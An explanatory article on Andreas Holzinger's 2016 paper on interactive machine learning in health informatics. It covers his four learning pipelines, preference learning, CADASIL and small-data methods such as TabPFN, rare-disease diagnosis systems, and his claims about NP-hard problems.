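# Andreas Holzinger's 2016 paper on when health informatics needs a human in the loop

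## What does the paper say, and how does it define interactive machine learning?

In machine learning, programs improve at a task by working through data. Health informatics applies computing to medical information such as patient records, scans and gene measurements. In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016), the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger asked when learning programs in medicine should run on their own and when a medical expert should take part while they learn. He answered that an expert's knowledge "can sometimes be indispensable".

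At the time, Holzinger headed the HCI-KDD research unit at the Medical University Graz, was an associate professor of applied computer science at Graz University of Technology, and was a visiting professor in Vienna. He had a doctorate in cognitive science (1998) and a habilitation, a postdoctoral qualification, in computer science (2003). The unit is named after human–computer interaction and knowledge discovery/data mining, and the paper came out of his programme to combine the two fields. The paper draws on psychology as well as computer science. One reason it gives for involving doctors is that they can often diagnose reliably without being able to state the rules they follow.

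The journal *Brain Informatics* received the manuscript on 13 December 2015 and published it online on 2 March 2016. Holzinger calls the 13-page paper a brief introduction, and it contains no experiment or data of his own. He discusses three problems where a person might help (grouping patients by many measurements at once, predicting how proteins fold, and anonymising patient records), then surveys the older branches of machine learning that interactive machine learning draws on, and closes with directions for research.

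Holzinger observes that most researchers work on automatic machine learning (aML), his term for learning that runs without human intervention once someone has started it. (AutoML is the automated choice and tuning of models, which is different.) He concludes that the ultimate goal is algorithms that learn "without any human-in-the-loop". But he thinks this goal "seems elusive in the near future" in medicine, where data are often few, complex or about rare cases, and he proposes interactive machine learning (iML) as a promising approach. He acknowledges that, in 2016, there was "little quantitative evidence" that iML works well and "practically no evidence" of how the interaction improves an algorithm. He suspects that aML dominates partly because it is easier to evaluate and so quicker to publish. An iML experiment is harder to repeat because the doctor who took part can't be copied the way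 data and algorithms can.

### Four pipelines

In supervised learning, the program receives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of inputs and correct answers, called labels, such as a skin photograph $x_i$ and its diagnosis $y_i$, and learns to predict the labels of new inputs. In unsupervised learning, it receives only the inputs $x_i$ and finds structure in them, for instance by grouping similar patients. In semi-supervised learning, only some examples have labels, and the program extends those labels to similar examples that have none.

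The central diagram of *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* sets iML beside these three as a fourth pipeline.

| Pipeline | What the person does before learning | What the person does during learning |
|---|---|---|
| A, unsupervised | Supplies raw data, no labels | Nothing |
| B, supervised | Labels the data, selects features, or both | Nothing |
| C, semi-supervised | Labels part of the data | Nothing |
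| D, interactive | May select data or features | Acts on the algorithm itself |

An expert can check the results at the end of any of the pipelines, and Holzinger notes that even pipeline A usually needs someone to tune its parameters. In pipeline D, the expert intervenes while the algorithm is still learning, "step-by-step influencing measures such as distance, cost functions, etc." A cost function measures how wrong the algorithm currently is, and the algorithm learns by minimising it. A distance measures how unlike two cases are. Someone has to decide what goes into each of these measures, and a doctor's choice may be better than the default.

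A small example shows what such an influence can do. The article gives a standard formula for the dissimilarity of two cases $i$ and $j$ across $n$ measurements:

$$d(i,j)=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|X_{ik}-X_{jk}\right|^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

With $r=1$ this adds up the differences. Take three invented patients, described by age in decades and by a blood marker on a ten-point scale: P is (4, 9), Q is (5, 3) and R is (9, 8). The distance from P to Q is 1 + 6 = 7 and from P to R it is 5 + 1 = 6, so a clustering algorithm would put P with R. Suppose a doctor looks at this provisional grouping, knows that the marker varies widely from day to day, and halves its weight. The distances become 4 and 5.5, and the algorithm groups P with Q instead. The doctor has changed how similarity is measured, and therefore every later grouping, without labelling any patient.

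Holzinger also cites a working system of roughly this kind, by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues. Their program proposes a clustering, the user asks it to split one group or merge two, and the program makes a local correction. This repeats until the user is satisfied. The aim is to satisfy the user with as few requests as possible.

Interactive machine learning differs from human oversight, in which a person checks or can overrule the outputs of a finished system. "Human in the loop" now often means oversight. A radiologist who confirms or rejects each finding of a trained program oversees it, but she doesn't change the program unless someone later uses her corrections to retrain it. In Holzinger's diagram, her work would be the final check, which is available even in pipeline A. Recent reviews use "human in the loop" for both activities. *Closing the AI-Loop* applies it to people involved in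 "training, validation, or decision-making", and *Human-in-the-loop machine learning with applications for population health* also covers both learning and decision-making. The 2016 article is about learning, so it has little bearing on whether doctors should sign off on an AI system's decisions.

Holzinger also hopes that the interaction in pipeline D will move the algorithm from a black box, whose workings nobody can follow, towards a "wished glass-box", which a person can see into and influence. A year later, in *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems*, Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2017) claimed that involving a person in the algorithm's work already amounts to opening the black box. That seems hasty. The doctor who halved a weight knew what the weight did, but a doctor who only picks the better of two outputs also influences the algorithm and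 may have no idea how it works.

### The definition and its roots

Holzinger defines interactive machine learning (iML) twice. In the abstract, it covers "algorithms that can interact with agents and can optimize their learning behavior" through the interaction, "where the agents can also be human". In the body of the article, the algorithms can interact with "both computational agents and human agents". An agent here is any person or program that acts and responds. In a short German article published just beforehand, *Interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, Holzinger stresses that the agents may be human or machine, which would make a person optional, although the second definition seems to require one.

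Holzinger traces interactive machine learning to three older branches of machine learning, which he dates to 1950, 1987 and 1996. The oldest is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds it settles on actions that bring a high long-run total. The youngest is active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, so that it needs fewer labels. Holzinger's example is a drug search by Manfred Warmuth and colleagues, whose program selected each new batch of compounds for laboratory testing, to find the ones that bind to a target in as few rounds as possible.

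Preference learning, the branch he dates to 1987, fits medicine particularly well, because a doctor can often tell which of two options is better without being able to put a number on either. Suppose a program shows a doctor two treatment plans, $r$ and $c$, and she picks $r$. The model that Holzinger describes, from Eric Brochu and colleagues (2007), assigns each plan an underlying valuation $f$ and assumes that her judgement on the day adds some random error: $u(r)=f(r)+e_r$ and $u(c)=f(c)+e_c$. She picks whichever $u$ is larger. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$, and so

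$$P(r \succ c)=\Phi\left(\frac{f(r)-f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The article prints $r$ and $c$ themselves in the numerator, evidently a slip for their valuations.) If $r$ is better than $c$ by one $\sigma$, the doctor picks it about 76% of the time; if it is better by two, about 92%.

The program searches for valuations that would have made the doctor's actual choices likely. If she chose $r$ in three comparisons out of four, the gap that fits best is about $0.95\sigma$. Assuming that similar plans have similar valuations also lets the program estimate valuations for plans she has never seen. Brochu and colleagues also gave their program a rule for choosing which items to show next, so that it finds the most valued one in few questions. This makes their method active learning as well as preference learning.

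Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with preferences, so their program learned from comparisons of which action was preferable in a given state. They tried it on the design of cancer treatment. Holzinger calls this a good example of the human-in-the-loop. But the experiment was a simulation, so it shows where a doctor's judgement could be used but did not test any doctors.

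### Hard cases

The definition covers many arrangements that do not look like pipeline D, but it excludes a common one. If a radiologist labels ten thousand scans and has no further involvement, that is ordinary supervised learning, because the algorithm never interacts with her.

If the algorithm instead chooses which scan the radiologist labels next, the process counts as interactive machine learning under Holzinger's definition. In a footnote, he gives the "oracles" of active learning, meaning whoever answers the algorithm's queries, as an example of the agents he has in mind. The radiologist still labels one scan at a time and doesn't adjust any distance or cost function. The only difference is that the algorithm now picks each scan based on what it has learned so far. The oracle need not be a person. In Warmuth's drug search, the answers came from biochemical tests.

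Two chess programs that improve by playing each other also meet the wording of the abstract, even though no person takes part. Holzinger discusses a real example in his German article, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. He describes it as communicating with an all-knowing oracle at every step. By his definition it should be iML, but he classes it as aML and suggests that it would become iML if people took the oracle's place. His classification follows pipeline D more closely than it follows his definition.

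Other researchers have deliberately built on the wider idea. In *Collaborative Interactive Learning*, Hanika, Herde and colleagues (2019) list humans, other smart systems, the internet and simulations as sources a system can learn from, and would reserve the human source, which is expensive, for rare but important situations. *Interactive Training* (2025) presents a framework in which a person or an AI agent can adjust a neural network's settings at any time during training. This closely resembles pipeline D when a person makes the adjustments, but the definition still applies when an AI agent makes them and no human expert is involved.

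Chatbots are harder to classify. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a model of reward to the choices, much as in the treatment example, and then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that score well. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) counts this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as human-in-the-loop learning because the feedback is integral to the learning process. Holzinger's wording also covers it, and the method combines two of his three roots. Whether it matches pipeline D depends on how developers run it. The raters shape what the algorithm optimises, but if developers gather all the comparisons before training, the raters are more like the radiologist with her ten thousand scans, and the reward model takes their place while the chatbot learns.

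Holzinger's definition is loose enough to include reinforcement learning and active learning, but for medicine he argues for pipeline D with a doctor in it. A success in either therefore supports his argument only if it depended on a person's intervention.

### Other uses of the term

In 2016 Holzinger wrote that the term iML was "not yet well used", probably meaning that it was not widespread, which is the wording in the German article. The term dates from at least 2003, when Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a model in which users train a classifier, look at its results and correct them. Their tool, Crayons, let an interface designer paint over parts of an image to show what the program should recognise, inspect the outcome, and paint again where it was wrong. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, surveyed the role of people in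 such systems and reported that the systems "are quickly becoming widespread". Holzinger cites neither work among his 98 references.

That earlier tradition grew out of a concern with users. Amershi and colleagues complain that the people who know a subject best have little part in building the models they will use, because specialists collect the data and make the technical choices. In *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents*, Chhibber and Law (2021) describe iML as essentially rapid, focused and incremental updating, which lets users see the effect of each correction and adapt the next. They treat active learning as a special case of iML, but note that several studies found active learning troublesome in truly interactive settings. They also cite work from 2001 by Malcolm Ware and colleagues, who showed that people with a good visual tool could produce better classifiers than automatic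 techniques did. The evidence in 2016, although thin, was therefore somewhat better than Holzinger's survey suggests.

Later reviewers defined interactive machine learning (iML) more narrowly. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022) require end-users to repeatedly supply training parameters, inspect outputs and give feedback on intermediate results, which excludes the chess programs. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) classify approaches by who controls the learning process. The system has control in active learning, the human expert has it in machine teaching, and the two interact more closely in iML. Holzinger's definition doesn't consider control. He treats active learning as a root of iML and counts its oracles as iML agents, whereas Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues separate active learning from iML.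 Their scheme is more useful for a hospital deciding what to ask of its doctors, because answering a program's queries is a different job from steering the program.

In 2017, Holzinger and colleagues acknowledged that people often apply the term iML to any user-facing machine learning. They wrote that some of what others call human-in-the-loop is "what we would rather call classic supervised ML approaches", and that some authors use the term to mean a person inside a physical feedback loop. They said that distinguishing iML from these other uses requires first defining the human's role in the loop, a position Holzinger kept in later work. Their reply works well enough for the radiologist who labels scans in advance, but less well for active learning, where the person supplies exactly the labels that supervised learning needs. If Holzinger wants to keep active learning inside iML, he has to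 distinguish iML from supervised learning by whether the person responds to the algorithm while it learns, not by what the person contributes.

### Objections

Holzinger raises concerns about pipeline D's robustness, subjectivity and replicability, and about whether a particular person's contribution can be transferred, but leaves them to future research. In his German article, he adds a more specific concern that people who interact with an algorithm tend to favour patterns they already know, although one purpose of machine learning is to find unexpected ones. He warns that this can cause overfitting, with the model fitted too closely to the user's expectations rather than to the training labels. He allows that this is sometimes desirable, for instance when the similarity in question is subjective. In pure discovery it has to be avoided, and he suggests analysing the user's hidden biases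 during the interaction, though he says that whether this can work is itself an experiment in iML.

Teachers can differ greatly in their results even on a simple task. Chhibber and Law had sixty crowdworkers each teach a chatbot to sort news articles into four categories by telling it which words mattered. With no prior training on labelled articles, the classifier started at a score of around 20%. Some of the most successful teachers raised it to around 70%, while the least successful lowered it to 10%. The number of words they taught did not explain the difference. Specialists judging cases in their own field might well agree more closely than crowdworkers sorting news. Still, an experiment with one doctor in the loop would reveal little about how another doctor would do.

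## Does automatic machine learning fail on small, complex or rare-case medical data?

Holzinger observes that automatic methods do best with many examples. Medicine often lacks them because some diseases are rare and records are full of missing, noisy or "dirty" entries. People, however, are "very capable" of learning patterns from relatively few samples. He concludes that an expert in the learning loop, such as a doctor, can make up for what the data lack.

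Holzinger is more confident about some steps of his argument than others. In the abstract, he writes that health researchers "sometimes" lack data and that interactive machine learning (iML) "may be of help". In the body, he writes that some medical problems make full automation "difficult or even impossible", and that the lack of data on rare diseases makes it "nearly impossible". He claims only that people "sometimes" outperform algorithms, for instance when quickly reading complex radiological images. He doubts full automation only for the near future, so his argument is mostly about the methods of 2016 and can become outdated.

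Holzinger's argument also doesn't rule out automatic learning that starts with prior knowledge. People need such knowledge to learn from few examples too: a radiologist who recognises a disease after three cases has seen thousands of other scans. Holzinger credits transfer learning, the carrying over of knowledge from one situation to another, for doctors' ability to take in a newly admitted patient at a glance. A doctor could supply prior knowledge during learning, as he proposes, but it could also come beforehand from other data, a reference database or simulated patients, and the learning could then run automatically. He lists transfer learning as a future challenge and cites a theoretical result by Jonathan Baxter that practice on enough related tasks reduces the number of examples a new task needs. Most of the later evidence against his argument comes from methods that use this idea.

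### CADASIL

Holzinger's example of a rare disease with few data is CADASIL, an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels that leads to strokes and dementia. Variants in the *NOTCH3* gene cause it. He puts its prevalence at 5 per 100,000, which would mean roughly 4,000 people in Germany. Any one hospital would see few of them, but pooled records could hold enough cases for many kinds of machine learning.

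For diagnosed patients, his figure is if anything a little high. *Contribution of "Omic" Studies to the Understanding of Cadasil* lists minimum estimates from Britain and Italy of 1.3 to 4.1 per 100,000 adults. But Cho, Nannoni and colleagues (2021), in *NOTCH3 variants are more common than expected in the general population*, used gene sequencing and found variants of the kind that cause CADASIL in 443 of 200,632 British volunteers, or 1 in 452. This is about a hundred times the expected rate and would mean more than 180,000 carriers in Germany. *Genetic epidemiology of moyamoya disease and CADASIL* estimates a carrier rate of 1 in 277 for Koreans.

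But not all carriers are patients. Cho and colleagues found that carriers had 2.3 times the odds of a stroke, and *Interaction Between Age and the NOTCH3 p.R544C Variant* cites evidence that many never develop the full syndrome. Only 11 of the 443 British carriers had a variant in the part of the gene that carries the highest risk. So data on mild cases are far more plentiful than the disease's prevalence would suggest, while the severe form is still rare.

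CADASIL is an awkward example in other ways. Holzinger writes that rare diseases often need rapid intervention and that doctors in emergencies need results in under five minutes, but CADASIL progresses from silent changes on brain scans to repeated strokes and disability. A gene test or skin biopsy can also confirm it, so a learning program would be more useful for deciding whom to test or judging how far the disease has advanced.

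Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) later tried automatic learning on CADASIL. In *Deep learning based on susceptibility-weighted MR sequence for detecting cerebral microbleeds*, they trained a neural network to tell three small-vessel diseases apart on brain scans. The patients from the training hospitals included 203 with the common, age-related type, 99 with a type caused by protein deposits, and only 34 with CADASIL. Experts marked tiny bleeds on the scans in advance, but no doctor intervened during training. The final system correctly classified 82% of 28 patients from another hospital, which used a different scanner, while a group of neurologists correctly classified 76%.

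The program did worse on the rare disease, CADASIL, than on the common type, especially at the new hospital. The AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the training hospitals, the average AUC was 0.83 for CADASIL and 0.87 for the common type. At the new hospital, it fell to 0.76 for CADASIL and rose to 0.95 for the common type. This is consistent with what Holzinger's argument would lead one to expect, but the test included only seven CADASIL patients, so a single patient can change the AUC by up to 0.14. Automatic learning was clearly possible with 34 CADASIL patients, but it was less reliable for them than for patients with the common type. It is unknown whether involving a neurologist in the training would have closed the gap.

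Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Association of imaging‐defined brain age with disease severity and adverse outcomes*, avoided the shortage by training their program without any CADASIL patients. It learned to estimate a person's age from the brain scans of 1,482 healthy people, so that a gap between estimated and actual age would indicate a departure from healthy ageing. They then applied it to 153 carriers of CADASIL variants, whom a single hospital in Taipei had recruited over ten years. The carriers' brains looked on average 8.1 years older than their actual age, compared with 1.1 years for 30 healthy controls, and the gap grew with the stage of the disease. It varies too much between people to serve as a diagnosis, with a standard deviation among carriers of about ten years.

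### The human kernel

Holzinger's main evidence that people generalise better than algorithms is an experiment on extending curves, by Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*. They compared people with Gaussian processes, a family of methods for fitting curves. A Gaussian process relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are and hence how closely the curve's heights at those points should agree. A common choice is

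$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets the distance over which similarity fades. With $\ell=1$, points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, but points three units apart have a similarity of only 0.01. Three units beyond the last data point, the data therefore have almost no influence, and the prediction falls back to an average. A person who sees a row of sawteeth expects more teeth.

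Wilson and colleagues asked 40 people, whom they recruited online, to extend a sawtooth and a staircase. They then worked backwards from the answers to the assumptions behind them. They treated each person's continuation as one sample from a shared process, and calculated how the predicted heights at every pair of positions varied together. If $Y$ has one column for each of $M$ people and $\bar y$ is their average prediction, the estimated kernel is

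$$\hat K=\frac{1}{M}YY^{\top}-\bar y\,\bar y^{\top}$$

New curves sampled from this "human kernel" kept the sawtooth and step patterns. Gaussian processes with two standard kernels, trained on the same data, did not continue these patterns convincingly.

The result is narrower than Holzinger's use of it suggests. The comparison is only with Gaussian processes, and it rests on how the curves look. For the staircase, the researchers first separated out the human responses that took between 50 and 200 seconds and didn't vary too much, because these "appeared reasonable". In another of their experiments, people ranked seven curves that all fitted the same five points. Their most common first choice, with 37% of the votes, was the curve that a standard automatic criterion also picks, ahead of the curve that had generated the data.

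More importantly, nobody in the study was in a learning loop. The researchers extracted a kernel from the participants' answers, and the kernel then extrapolates without them. Wilson and colleagues hoped that such work would "help automate machine learning". Their experiment supports the claim that people hold useful assumptions standard algorithms lack. But it also suggests that researchers can collect those assumptions once and build them into an algorithm, which is a reason to doubt that people must stay in the loop.

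### Small tables

Much medical data comes in tables with one row per patient. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained to learn from such tables. It is a foundation model, meaning that it is trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. They generated about 100 million artificial tables. For each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, ran random numbers through it, and used some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the outcome to predict. They then trained TabPFN to predict hidden outcomes in these tables. Given a real table, TabPFN processes the rows with known outcomes and the new rows together and predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without further training.

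This works because practice gives the network a sense of which relationships are plausible. In statistical terms, it approximates an average over possible mechanisms $\phi$, each weighted by its probability given the table $D$:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{\phi}p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)$$

Suppose there are only two possible mechanisms, both equally likely. In one, patients with a certain marker have an 80% risk of a disease; in the other, the marker is irrelevant and the risk is 50%. The first three patients with the marker all have the disease. The first mechanism would produce that result with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.125, so the first now has a probability of about 0.80. The predicted risk for a fourth patient with the marker is 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 50%, or 74%. Three examples were informative because the possible mechanisms and their risks were already known.

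Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On the classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds on average and beat methods that had four hours to tune their settings. It did as well with half the rows as the next best method did with all of them. It also coped well with missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns, which are among the defects Holzinger lists. The current version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), is still trained only on artificial tables. It handles up to a million rows, or up to 20,000 columns if there are no more than 1,000 rows. Handling that many columns matters for gene data, where measurements often far outnumber patients.

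The advantage is much less clear in clinical use. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version, TabPFN 2.5, with twelve conventional methods on twelve medical tasks. TabPFN beat the best conventional method on two tasks and lost on ten, though mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. Shaktah's team suggests that artificial tables may not capture the noise and variety of real clinical data. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement with Hollmann's team, who scored methods from 0 for the worst on each dataset to 1 for the best, which makes small differences look large. Shaktah's team compared TabPFN with whichever of the twelve methods did best on each task, which is a hard standard to beat.

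Shaktah's smallest dataset had 788 patients, so the comparison has little bearing on very small datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes both small and large ones. It compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a widely used conventional method. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes table and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart-disease table, but both leads are smaller than the variation between runs. It scored lower than XGBoost on two large intensive-care databases, with 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792.

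It hardly matters for Holzinger's argument which of these methods performs best, since all of them are automatic. Small or messy tables don't by themselves require a doctor in the loop. Hollmann and colleagues do say that top performance often needs domain expertise to clean the data, choose and combine columns, and frame the problem. Most of that is the kind of human input that Holzinger's diagram allows in supervised learning, before the algorithm starts.

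The same approach is available for medical images. Shaktah and colleagues describe how developers train foundation models for pathology and radiology on large collections of unlabelled data, so that users can adapt them to a task with fewer labelled examples. Someone still has to check the adapted model on patients with the rare condition, because good overall accuracy can hide a weak result on the smallest group, as it did with Wu's scan classifier.

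### Diagnosing rare diseases

A program that needed hundreds of patients for each of the thousands of rare diseases would be hopeless. One way around this is to start from what specialists have already written down. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* begins with a single "standard case" per disease, taken from a reference database of symptoms. The researchers made more cases by blending two existing cases and by replacing some symptoms with vaguer or unrelated ones. The pipeline reportedly performed better than human experts.

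For *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions*, researchers created 20 artificial patients for each of 2,134 genetic disorders, 42,680 in all. They compared some of these with 121 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people still undiagnosed after ordinary investigations. The real patients averaged 24.1 recorded symptoms and 13.1 candidate genes, and the matching simulated patients averaged 21.6 and 13.9. SHEPHERD, a diagnosis system from some of the same researchers, learns from simulated patients of this kind. Such data can only be as good as the knowledge behind them, so this method can't simulate a disease that nobody has described.

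Newer systems look up information instead. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) presents DeepRare, in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, uses more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources to produce a ranked list of diagnoses. It covers 3,134 diseases, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). On LIRICAL, a public set of 370 cases, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.5% of cases. When it could also search 67,795 solved cases, this rose to between 51.6% and 56.0%. Pooled records therefore help a lot, even if each disease contributes only a few patients. The BMJ commentary *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) says DeepRare addresses data scarcity, but that its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

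In all these systems, experts contributed a great deal by describing diseases and diagnosing the earlier patients, but they did so before the program ran. Some researchers rely on experts even less. *Performance and clinical utility of a new supervised machine-learning pipeline* describes a search of hospital records for patients with a rare inherited disease, an *NPHP1* ciliopathy. The researchers deliberately kept expert knowledge to a minimum because knowledge of these diseases is still changing. If an expert is wrong about a poorly understood disease, a program that learns from the expert will be wrong too. The study reports very good performance despite a very low number of patients.

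Automatic systems still fail often. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found language models less accurate than traditional rare-disease software, but that software is also automatic. Poor performance at new hospitals is a more serious problem for Holzinger's critics. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a language model on solved cases improves its results on similar patients but often worsens them on patients from elsewhere, including a separate group with rare diseases. The system's developers attribute this to memorised links between symptoms and diseases. They used reinforcement learning, which is also automatic, to train the program to search for evidence, and it generalised better.

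### An expert in the loop

*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for Holzinger's proposal. Its system, liteOdyssey, is a set of written instructions for diagnosis that a language model follows. The instructions were first based on an expert's way of working. In each round, the model tried to diagnose the same 50 patients, and a second model used an expert's marking scheme to find errors in the reasoning and propose a change. A clinician accepted the change only if it was medically sound and did not worsen the results on the 50 cases. Of the 42 rounds, 17 led to changes. This process is close to pipeline D, except that the clinician acts on instructions instead of a distance or cost function.

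liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 public cases, compared with 26.5% for the same language model without the instructions or any medical tools. The figures were almost the same for diseases not used in development (59.0% and 25.9%), so the instructions did not simply contain answers to the 50 cases. Nguyen and colleagues also added the components one at a time, with slightly stricter scoring.

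| What the language model had | Right disease first, LIRICAL (370 cases) | Right disease first, diseases missing from a standard index (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's features only | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| An automatically improved prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% |
| The same prompt and medical databases | 44.9% | 30.7% |
| The full instructions and tools | 55.9% | 60.7% |

The last step doubled the success rate on diseases missing from the index. These diseases are often recently described, so they probably have the fewest examples. Access to information was evidently not enough without a good procedure for weighing it.

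The gain was much smaller for harder cases. Among 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first for 20.4%, against 16.7% for the language model alone, even after clinicians had helped adapt the instructions to 50 of these patients. For the other 465, the figures were 19.1% and 15.5%. Physicians who did not know which system had written each answer also modestly preferred liteOdyssey's. The language model alone had no medical databases, so some of this small gain may come from the databases rather than the experts' guidance.

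The experiment also can't show how much the results depended on having clinicians inside the loop. The full instructions combine an expert's starting procedure, an expert's marking scheme, revisions proposed by a language model and clinicians' decisions about which revisions to accept. Experts could have supplied the first two in advance. To isolate the effect of the clinicians' decisions, the researchers would have to let the second model accept its own revisions whenever the results on the 50 cases held up, and none of their four configurations does this. The researchers froze the instructions after development, and the system now diagnoses new patients without an expert, much as the human kernel extends new curves without the people who shaped it.

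## Can a human helper make a hard computational problem easier?

Besides arguing from small data, Holzinger argues in his 2016 article that people can help with computation. His boldest claim is that with a human agent in the learning phase, "what would otherwise be an NP-hard problem, reduces greatly in complexity". He reasons that the person uses experience to pick out promising samples, so the algorithm no longer has to search an exponential number of possibilities. Later he says more cautiously that human experience can help to solve such problems efficiently, "or at least optimize them acceptably for a human end-user". This later claim is plausible, but the earlier one rests on a misunderstanding of NP-hardness.

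### NP-hardness

A class of problems is NP-hard if, among other things, nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. A well-known example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through $n$ cities. The number of possible tours is

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

which is 12 for five cities, 181,440 for ten and about $6\times10^{16}$ for twenty. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years for twenty cities and about ten million years for twenty-five. Better methods skip most of the tours, but no known method is fast on every possible map.

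NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a class of problems as they get larger, so a particular map can still be easy. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Road Trips* recounts how Held and Karp proved in 1970 that a 12,955-mile tour of 57 cities was the shortest of more than $10^{74}$ possible tours.

A helper's good guesses don't change whether a problem is NP-hard. Suppose someone correctly says that two of twenty cities are neighbours on the shortest tour. This rules out about 90% of the possible tours. But with twenty-one cities, the same hint would leave twice as many tours as the twenty-city map had without any hint. The helper would have to supply more and more hints as the map grew, and a single wrong hint could rule out the best tour. In their 2017 preprint, Holzinger and colleagues explain NP-hardness in terms of the worst case, yet they write that a doctor can help to solve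 problems "which otherwise would remain NP-hard".

### Three medical cases

Holzinger's first example is subspace clustering, which groups patients by subsets of their attributes. Different subsets may reveal different groups, and thirty attributes have more than a billion subsets. With many attributes, the distances between patients become nearly equal, so an algorithm that uses all the attributes may find nothing reliable. Holzinger points out that similarity depends on the purpose, so a technician might group the cars in a showroom by cylinder capacity, while a mother of three might group them by storage space. A doctor can likewise say which attributes matter for the question at hand. This narrows the search a great deal, but mainly because she has specified what counts as a good grouping.

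In k-anonymization, a hospital removes or coarsens details in a table until each row is identical to at least $k-1$ others. Doing this with little loss of information is hard, and the table may still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose two released records give the age as 60–69, and one lists diabetes and the other prostate cancer. Anyone who knows that one of the two patients is a woman can infer that she has diabetes. Holzinger argues that a person who knows the local population and culture can best judge what an attacker might already know. That is a good reason to involve a person, but the person is again helping to define the problem, and finding the way to guard against that knowledge that loses the least information is no easier than before.

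Protein folding is the only one of Holzinger's examples in which the person mainly helps with the search. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Holzinger notes that finding the best fit between a chain and a known structure is NP-hard. His example of human help is Foldit, an online game whose players work on protein structures.

Automatic learning has since made this example out of date. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted many protein structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods, with no player or biologist steering each prediction. It learned regularities of natural proteins and isn't guaranteed to find the best fold for an arbitrary chain, so it didn't make an NP-hard problem easy either. But this limit hardly matters to biologists, who want the structures of real proteins.

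AlphaFold does not weaken Holzinger's argument about small datasets, because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures determined over decades of laboratory work. Few rare diseases have comparable data.

### An expert who knows the answer

One version of Holzinger's claim holds. Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David (2016), in *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries*, proved that an expert's answers can make a hard clustering problem tractable. They studied k-means, which divides $n$ points into $k$ clusters to minimise the total squared distance between each point and its cluster's centre. Finding the best division is NP-hard even for points on a plane, so a doctor who narrowed thirty attributes down to two could still face an NP-hard problem.

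In their setting, the program may ask an expert whether two points belong to the same cluster. The clusters must also be reasonably well separated. For a cluster with centre $\mu$, every point $x$ inside it and every point $y$ outside it must satisfy

$$\gamma\, d(x,\mu) < d(y,\mu)$$

for some margin $\gamma$ greater than 1. The program first asks about randomly chosen points until it has enough members of one cluster to estimate its centre. It then sorts all the points by their distance from that estimate. Because of the margin, the members come first in the list and everything else comes after them, so the program only has to find the boundary. It asks about the point in the middle, then about the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. With a million patients, this takes about twenty questions. The program then removes the finished cluster and starts on the next.

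In total, the program needs on the order of

$$k^2\log k + k\log n$$

questions, and it finds the right clustering with high probability in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Without the expert, the problem is NP-hard for margins up to about 1.84, at least when the number of clusters grows with the data. The bound hides a strong dependence on the margin, however. The number of questions for estimating centres grows with $1/(\gamma-1)^4$, so reducing the margin from 1.84 to 1.1 multiplies it by about 5,000.

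Ashtiani and colleagues also showed that the problem stays hard if the expert answers too few questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers, so a computer could try every set, compute the resulting clusterings and keep the best one without the expert. More generally, if the number of questions grows only like $\log k+\log n$, the number of possible sets of answers grows polynomially. A computer could still try them all efficiently, so the problem remains NP-hard.

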